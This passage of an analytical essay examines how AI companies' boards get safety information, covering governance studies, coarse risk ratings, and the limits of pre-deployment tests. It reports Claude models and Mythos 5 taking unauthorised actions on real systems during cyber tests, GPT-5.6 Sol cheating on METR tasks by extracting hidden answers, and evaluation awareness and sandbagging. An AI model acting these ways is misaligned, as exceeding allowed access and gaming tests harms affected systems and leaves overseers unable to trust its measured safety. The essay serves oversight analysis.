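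In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues suggested that poorly informed directors may push a company into unprofitable choices. This fits Adams and Ferreira's warning about independent but uninformed directors, but it does not show that executives withheld anything. Some businesses are hard for outsiders to understand, and a frontier AI developer is probably one of them. The study also measured company performance, which a safety committee may hurt when it rightly delays a dangerous release.

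There is also evidence that outside directors know quite a lot. To test the criticism that executives can simply withhold information from directors, Ravina and Sapienza (2009), in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, examined the returns directors made when they traded their own company's shares. A director with no special knowledge should do no better than the market. The published version reports that independent directors beat the market substantially when they bought, and at most time horizons did only slightly worse than the company's executives. An earlier version also found that they beat the market when they sold before bad news or around a restatement, which is a correction to published accounts.

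The gap between directors and executives was wider at companies with the weakest governance, where outside oversight would be most useful. Directors on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, earned more from trading the company's shares than its other independent directors did. They may have learned more by seeing more of the company's records, although companies may also pick financially skilled people for that committee. The study measures knowledge that helps someone trade shares, so a director could know that next quarter's sales will be poor without knowing whether the safety team gave a model enough attempts at a test.

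Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied boards more directly by reading a year of minutes from each of a group of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. According to NBER's summary of the research, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?*, the minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at nine companies between 2007 and 2009. Supervision made up 67% of the issues boards discussed. Boards had only one option to consider on 99% of issues, and they disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time.

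It is hard to tell why disagreement was rare. The chief executives may have made good proposals, dropped the ones they expected to lose, or told the directors too little for them to object. The single option is more revealing, because a board that sees only one plan can approve it, reject it or ask for more work, but cannot easily tell what else management considered. For a safety committee, the missing alternative might be a slower release or a stronger safeguard that staff had proposed.

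Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe the boards they studied as active monitors. Directors asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or did not vote in line with the chief executive. The description seems fair, but directors can only follow up on what they notice, and minutes of what people said don't show what directors never heard about.

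More supervision can also weaken a board's advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. Companies with such boards overpaid their executives less, manipulated their earnings less, and tied the chief executive's job more closely to results, but the boards gave weaker strategic advice. This could be the trade-off that Adams and Ferreira described, or the directors could have been too busy. Another possibility, raised in *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity*, is that directors who spend more time on fully independent committees have fewer chances to question managers. A safety committee that meets without executives should therefore also make time to question them.

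### How far this applies to AI developers

Chief executives at AI companies have less freedom to stay silent than Adams and Ferreira assume. Anthropic and OpenAI both have procedures for reporting to their overseers, but management still chooses much of the detail. Crawford and Sobel's theory of vague reports therefore fits these companies better than a theory in which the chief executive shares everything or nothing.

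In Adams and Ferreira's model, chief executives share information because they want good advice, and how useful that advice is depends partly on the board's expertise. OpenAI's leaders may have more to gain from discussing a difficult test with a machine learning professor than Anthropic's would from discussing it with a former judge. But OpenAI's committee can also delay a release, so OpenAI's leaders have more to lose if the discussion goes badly.

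These theories also treat management as one person, but the staff who run safety tests may want much the same thing as the overseers. If a safety researcher has a bias of 0.01 and the chief executive has a bias of 0.1, the researcher can credibly choose among seven messages, and the chief executive between only two. A committee would then learn more from the researcher's own account than from the leadership's summary, but only if the account reached it unedited.

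However, staff can be biased too. Someone whose promotion depends on the leadership may lean towards its view, and a team that wants a bigger budget may exaggerate a danger. The board in the worked example could interpret management's words correctly only because it knew the bias's exact size (0.1) and direction, both of which real overseers have to guess.

A manager who shares the board's aims can still make honest mistakes. The manager in Crawford and Sobel's theory knows the true risk, whereas Anthropic's staff were estimating it from a coarse survey and other imperfect evidence. If they had told the board everything they believed, they would have passed on their errors too.

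Managers should be more candid when they brief the same directors repeatedly, because a committee that catches a misleading summary can demand much more evidence before the next launch. This weakens the assumption that managers lose nothing by making misleading statements. The deterrent works well for claims that are soon tested in use. If management says that a safeguard is hard to break and users break it within a week, the committee will remember the error when it reads the next summary.

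Management's track record is a much less reliable guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose management calls the risk from each release negligible when the chance of catastrophe is really 1 in 50. After ten releases, there is still an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that nothing has gone wrong and management's record looks perfect. Concern for reputation can also discourage warnings, since a researcher who has raised three false alarms may hesitate to raise a fourth.

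Publication gives managers another reason to be careful, because outsiders can challenge what they write. METR challenged Anthropic's sentence about the survey, but only about two months after the report came out. Outsiders who read only published documents also face the problem Dye described, because they cannot tell whether the company left out a test or never ran it. Employees who receive Anthropic's unredacted report and assessors with access to internal records are more likely to know. Overseers could ask both groups directly which results are missing from the papers they have been given.

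## What a one-word risk rating leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's theory, a manager who leans towards launching can credibly distinguish only a few levels of risk. AI companies also rate risk on scales with only a few levels, and a director may hear a one-word rating without the pages of argument behind it. To use the rating, she has to know what the company was rating, and the main developers do not all rate the same thing.

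### What the scales measure

OpenAI's scale rates what a model can do. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and OpenAI scored each model once before safeguards and once after. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower. The April 2025 version dropped the Low and Medium levels and the score after safeguards. A model is now High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too.

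Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, also rates capability. Its "critical capability levels" each mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a serious threat in an area such as cyberattacks. A September 2025 version added a level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

One of the two kinds of rating Anthropic uses is a set of capability thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons that its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is for models that could help people who have basic technical training. CB-2 is for models that could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon. In its policy, Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

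The other kind of rating, such as "very low" or "low", judges overall risk after taking the company's protections into account. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model could do before anyone adds safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the danger that Anthropic thinks remains afterwards. Because the two ratings measure different things, OpenAI could rate a model "Critical" and Anthropic could rate an equally capable model with equally good safeguards "low".

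Directors cannot compare the two companies on cyberattacks, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them and its Risk Reports give them no rating. A security blogger's reading of the latest report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that incidents in cyber testing nevertheless changed the document more than anything else did.

### One label for different findings

OpenAI's cyber ratings in 2026 show how much the evidence behind a label can vary. In February, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as High. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but chose the label as a precaution because it could not rule it out. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it designated Astra Critical, the first of its models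 to receive that rating.

In February, OpenAI therefore rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" because it was unsure about the model, whereas it rated Astra "Critical" only after reaching a conclusion. While it was still unsure in August, OpenAI did not apply the "Critical" label, but it did pause internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

A committee given only the labels would see a rise from High to Critical in about seven months. But if GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High, the models improved faster than the labels suggest. To notice this, the committee would need to know which ratings were precautionary.

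Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its June system card for Mythos 5. It "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which is a decision about safeguards and leaves open whether the model has those capabilities. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. A director who heard only "CB-2 not crossed" for each model would not know that the judgment had become less clear.

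The threshold had also changed. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts, not other ways it might help.

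In the June system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds close to the 2025 threshold, so someone applying the older wording might have reached a different answer. A director comparing "not crossed" in 2025 with "not crossed" in 2026 would be comparing results against two different thresholds. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model, and the new version may describe the danger better.

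Even an unchanged threshold can be unclear. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling the improvement in AI systems or doubling researchers' productivity. Twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much improvement.

### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 used almost the same words. In April, Anthropic again chose "very low" for a stronger model, Mythos Preview, even though it judged the risk to be higher than for previous models.

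Anthropic changed its risk rating to "low" in August. Axios reported the change under the headline *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but the article noted that Anthropic still considered the risk of the most serious harms low. Both descriptions are accurate, and a manager could use either to brief a board.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the reason Anthropic gave: "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents. In three cases, an outside company's misconfigured test environment left Claude models connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately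 gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

According to the security blogger, the institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, models acted against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the new rating.

Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The change from "very low" to "low" therefore reflects caution more than a revised argument. A director who heard only "low" would not know this. Mowshowitz agrees with the choice because he thinks there is enough uncertainty to justify "low" even for someone who accepts all of Anthropic's main claims.

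The Next Web concludes that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty and not to new evidence, but the two are hard to separate because surprising behaviour in tests is evidence about whether Anthropic's argument can be trusted. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it has a serious flaw. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 1 in 50,000. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the overall risk becomes about 1 in 9,000, more than five times as high, even though the argument itself is unchanged.

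### Whether numbers stand behind the words

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. In the misalignment section, it divides the risk into several kinds of misalignment and treats the risk from each as the product of three factors: how likely that kind is, how much harm it would be expected to cause, and what share of that harm the company's protections would fail to stop.

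However, the main claims use words instead of numbers in this formula. Anthropic says that severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected is "very unlikely", and that its protections are "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it. Mowshowitz lists definitions from the section, including those of "pervasive" and "severe", but none of them gives a probability for "low" or "very low".

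A reader has to choose numbers for the words before multiplying them. One reader might take "very unlikely" as 1 in 1,000 and assume the protections would stop 80% of the harm, which gives 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Another might choose 1 in 20 and 55%, which gives 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225. The second answer is more than 100 times the first, before either reader has estimated how bad the harm would be, and both could reasonably believe they had followed Anthropic's argument.

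Numbers would also have made the overall risk easier to check. Anthropic separately rates the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model as "low". Mowshowitz notes that the overall risk therefore had to be at least "low" whatever happened in the cyber tests, since it cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Perhaps Anthropic meant "very low" to apply only to accidental misalignment, or used "low" loosely in one of the two places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later assessed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but a director reading in August had to resolve the question herself.

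The report also rated other risks "low". By the blogger's account, the rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons rose to "low" after Anthropic discovered that some filters had been missing. The rating for novel weapons stayed at "low", with substantial uncertainty. The rating for automated research also stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests.

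That last "stays" is puzzling, because the February rating for automated research that METR reviewed was "very low". Either Anthropic raised the rating or the blogger confused two words that Anthropic uses for different levels of risk. Confusing them would be easy, and would hide the kind of change that a board should ask about.

### When a category is too wide

Even if a company defined "low" as a chance of catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year, its risk could rise a hundredfold while the board read "low" every year. But a rise of only about a fifth, from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 9,000, would change the rating from "very low" to "low".

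Differences in risk within the "low" category could easily change what the board should do. Imagine that a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and that a safeguard costing $10 million a year would prevent it. If the annual risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year and the safeguard is not worth buying. If the risk is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the safeguard is well worth buying. The break-even point is 1 in 1,000, so the board needs to know whether the risk is above or below that, and a rating of "low" could mean either.

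Several low risks can also add up to one that is not low. If a company has four independent risks, each at 1 in 100, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 1 in 25. A table with "low" in every row can therefore make the overall risk look lower than it is.

Many companies rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that typical matrices can put very different risks in the same cell, which he called "range compression". He also showed that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

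He also showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a simple matrix might measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and split each at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both are below 0.5, "high" if both are above, and "medium" otherwise. A hazard with a probability and severity of 0.49 each has an expected harm of 0.24 and is rated low. Another with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1 has an expected harm of only 0.09 but is rated medium.

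Risk ratings mislead most when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. In one of Cox's examples, each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. The hazards rated low then have expected harms between 0.125 and about 0.14, while those rated medium have expected harms of 0.125 or less. Someone who dealt with the medium hazards first would have the order backwards and would do better by choosing at random. AI developers face a similar pattern, since minor misuse is common and catastrophes are rare.

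Cox's results on ranking do not apply directly to OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's levels, which describe capabilities rather than multiply likelihood by severity. They are more relevant to Anthropic's misalignment rating, which does combine such factors, and to any board that puts AI risks into an ordinary corporate risk matrix alongside lawsuits and power cuts.

### How people read words for probability

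A definition helps less than one might expect if readers have to look it up. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked members of the public what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's report conveyed.

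The answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, even among people who could consult its definitions. They also depended partly on what people already believed about climate change. Participants did better when each sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. Budescu and other colleagues repeated the study in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people again read the words as closer to 50% than intended, and that adding the ranges again helped.

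Directors may interpret "low" differently from the general public, and a committee can ask management what it means. But members who each think they understand the word have little reason to ask. If one takes it as 1 in 20 and another as 1 in 10,000, they may both vote to approve a release even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 500. If their readings depend on how worried they already were about AI, as the climate results suggest, the rating will also do little to change their minds.

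### Why companies use categories anyway

The best argument for categories is that a company can agree in advance what each one requires. OpenAI did not need to settle exactly how capable GPT-5.3-Codex was before applying the safeguards for a High model. Anthropic could do the same with CB-1. When a test is inconclusive, putting strong protections on a harmless model usually does less harm than leaving them off a dangerous one, and a category lets a company apply those protections quickly.

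This works only if the company has decided on the action and sticks to it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's framework specified no safeguards for Critical cyber capability when Astra reached it. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would rather they honoured thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because companies in a hurry to release will find reasons to dismiss it. Williams and Freund put more weight on realism. They think it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow.

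Categories also avoid false precision. No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a figure such as 0.37% would look far more scientific than it was. A manager could choose a figure just below a limit as easily as a convenient word. But these objections apply more to exact figures than to ranges. A company that gives a range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 reveals more of its uncertainty than one that writes "low".

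A small set of words also makes changes easy to notice. Journalists reported Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" within a day, and they might well have ignored a move from 0.02% to 0.03%. But they had less reason to notice when Anthropic reported a higher risk for Mythos Preview in April, because the rating stayed the same.

### What could go beside the word

A board could keep the one-word rating and ask for a few more lines, which a director could read in less than a minute. For an imaginary model, management might write that the risk is "low", with a best estimate of 1 in 3,000 over the next six months and a plausible range from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 300. It might add that its confidence is moderate because one important test was inconclusive, and that two of eleven internal reviewers would have chosen a higher rating, which starts at 1 in 100.

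The estimates would still be judgments, and a manager who wanted to launch the model could set them too low. But a range, unlike a rating of "low", is specific enough to be proved wrong, and directors can ask how management arrived at each end of it.

Much of this information already exists inside the companies. Anthropic says in its August report that it is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations than about misalignment that appears everywhere. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, who raises the same concern as Mowshowitz that the company may have shaped its models to do well on the alignment tests it knew it would run.

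The distance to the next threshold is harder to report, because it depends on the measure. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below some of its critical capability levels so that it can report when a model is approaching one. A single measure may not be enough. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to about a month of progress. A board that heard only the index result might think automated research was further away than the researcher test suggests.

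Management could also state what evidence would change the rating. Anthropic's misalignment argument depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to plan or carry out harmful actions without leaving signs that its monitoring would catch. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A director who knew that could ask at every meeting whether any test or incident since the last report had shown a model hiding what it was doing.

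## How far the tests themselves can be trusted

A board could see every score, caveat and transcript from a test and still misjudge the risk, because the test itself may be a poor guide to it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on more than 100 experts to summarise the science of AI safety in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and concluded that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*).

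Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model may detect that it is being tested. The tasks may be too easy or have little to do with the danger being assessed. Even a well-designed test may produce too little data to support a conclusion.

### Getting the most out of a model

A test result shows what a model did with one set of tools and prompts, and a better set-up can raise the score. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026, scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line computer work (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). It scored 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the job to additional AI agents. If the scores are percentages of tasks solved, the model failed over a quarter fewer tasks in that mode.

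OpenAI had good reason to look for the set-up with the highest score. Outside testers often have less time to look. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access. Anthropic's staff and any attackers would have months to find better ways of using the model. METR called its work preliminary and noted that it was not checking whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes external testing as consistent with the company's own view that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers. That is accurate, but a director could easily take it to mean that METR had checked the model against Anthropic's threshold.

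### When a model recognises the test

When a model detects that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains how it could distort results. In a capability evaluation, a model might sandbag, which means hiding a dangerous skill that would bring more scrutiny or retraining. In a behaviour evaluation, it might act more honestly than in ordinary use. Either behaviour would make the model look safer than it is.

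Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model would sabotage the developer's work. A behaviour test catches 90% of such models and never fails a sound one. If the model passes, the chance of sabotage falls to about 0.5%. But if bad models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 10% of them, the chance after a pass is still about 4.5%. In either case, the board would hear that the model had passed.

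Nobody knows how often this happens. Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). METR (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, mainly about evaluation awareness. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. As in its review of the section on automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low but based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident.

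When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated fairly openly and reasoned about its test environment. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches these faults would probably catch worse ones. But it warned that it could become more concerned about future models that misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If the number of incidents falls from one report to the next, a director therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether the models misbehaved less or the monitoring missed more.

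METR relies little on staged tests of behaviour. In a study of four developers' internal models in early 2026, it put more weight on real incidents and on the incentives that training had created. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study.

### Running out of hard tasks

GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, had already scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench, so Sol's 88.8 was a new record by less than a point. When models can do nearly everything in a test, the test cannot measure how far their abilities extend beyond it, so a small gain might mean a small improvement or just that there was little left to gain.

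METR's best-known measure, the "50% time horizon", has a similar problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it to express a model's ability in human terms. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model solves nine in ten of the tasks that take a person one hour, half of those that take eight hours, and one in ten of those that take 64 hours, its 50% time horizon is eight hours. The figure does not describe how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

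To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need enough tasks that the model fails. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take a person 16 hours or more. A few odd results on those five can therefore greatly change the estimate for a strong model.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

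In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

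METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also tried discarding those attempts and counting them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A board paper might quote only one of these figures. If it quoted 11.3 hours, Sol would look roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, a comparison made in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Directors would have little reason to delay the launch of a model that seemed no better than one the public had used since February. If it quoted 270 hours, they would read that Sol could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person nearly seven weeks of work, and might want an emergency meeting.

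METR had to throw away all its data on several of the most informative long tasks to get the middle figure, so that figure may be a less sensible compromise than it looks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The usual rule is defensible, since a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks if it had not found a way to cheat, so 11.3 hours may be too low. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A board paper would need to include that judgment. Otherwise, even a director who saw all three figures could assume that the true one was somewhere in between.

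METR still judged, based on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI had supplied those other scores, so METR's outside opinion rested partly on the company's own testing.

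Models other than Sol also cheat. In METR's study of the four developers, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary. METR added much longer tasks to its set in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still described the abilities they were testing as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

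### Whether the test measures the danger

Longer tasks will not make a test more trustworthy if they are unlike the jobs the test is supposed to represent. Developers and testers favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that either runs or fails. Developers can also train models on such tasks more easily, so models may improve faster on tests than in those jobs.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model that can write software for days may still be poor at choosing what to research.

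Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's time-horizon measure suggests, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. The data are weaker evidence about the most a model could do, since staff may give AI only the work they already trust it with. Naam also had little data from Anthropic.

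Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even on a well-chosen test, a point has no fixed size, unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. One model may therefore be better than another without anyone being able to tell how much better. A director who hears that a model gained five points should ask what it can now do that the previous one could not.

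Models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helped beginners in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models without safety filters from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

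Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In Anthropic's earlier trial with Claude Opus 4, one of the models available in this trial, people with AI scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The two trials had different participants and measured different outcomes, so their results are not directly comparable. But a board that had seen only the written trial would probably have expected AI to help much more than it did in this one.

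The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Some people may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and everyone had only four hours of training in using AI. Yet those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so it is unclear how much they would have gained from better prompting.

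### One trial, two accurate summaries

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in completing the core tasks. Chance could easily explain the gap, but the result does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

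The team also pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success by about a quarter, to 2.62. Under their model, there was about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

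A manager could accurately tell the board either that a randomised trial found no significant benefit to novices or that AI might more than double a novice's chance of success at a typical task. A committee might well tighten safeguards after reading the second statement but not the first. To treat the board fairly, the manager would need to report the estimate with its interval and explain that the trial was too small to distinguish no benefit from a doubling.

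The choice of which participants to count can change the summary. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more skilled users could do better. Their participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff also had too little data, as would any director who sent a model a handful of questions.

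### When specialists disagree

Recruiting more experts may not solve these problems, because the experts disagree too. In August 2026, Anthropic maintained that its models had not crossed its threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

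METR also estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess for October was about twice the rate of a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the best guess is about at the threshold, and the range includes values well below and above it.

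METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment as suggesting that Anthropic had already crossed the line. He notes that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

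People who study AI progress for a living disagree on these estimates, so a director who finds the evidence confusing is not necessarily missing technical knowledge. A machine learning professor on the board could explain why the estimates differ but probably could not settle which is right. The board would learn more by hearing the best case for a higher estimate alongside management's own.

### When an imperfect test is good enough

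A board can still rely on an imprecise test if the result is far enough below the dangerous level. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but even a model with a 350-minute horizon would be far from automating AI research. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models.

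Suppose serious danger began at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Every value in METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be well below that threshold. Sol would be safely below it if METR counted cheating as failure, but above it if cheating counted as success. The same kind of test could rule out serious danger for the older model but not for the newer one.

The direction in which a test tends to err also matters. A test that probably understates a model's ability can justify stronger safeguards but not weaker ones. If a test exaggerates the danger, as written biology tests may do when the concern is novices using a model, a low score is more reassuring and a high one less alarming.

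Counting cheating as failure may make Sol's time horizon too low, while using tidy tasks may make it too high as a guide to real research. Nobody has measured both errors well enough to know which is larger.

When the margin is too small for a test to be conclusive, a company can apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold for automated research, it plans to have taken serious steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. METR's best estimate is already at that threshold, so Anthropic's board may have to decide whether to insist on those steps before anyone can prove that the company needs them.

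## When overseers were told late, wrongly or not at all

On at least three occasions since 2022, the overseers of OpenAI or Anthropic lacked, or may have lacked, important safety information. The reason was different each time, so a remedy for one failure may do nothing about the others. Former OpenAI directors say that the company's chief executive misinformed the board in 2022 and 2023. In 2026, OpenAI staff noticed warning signs for weeks before the company's AI agents broke into another company, and nothing published so far shows that the warnings reached the board. At Anthropic, a safety filter was off for part of the company's traffic for eleven months without management knowing.

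### What OpenAI's directors say they were told

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, explained the decision in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could not know how well those processes worked. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Toner did not make these allegations under oath.

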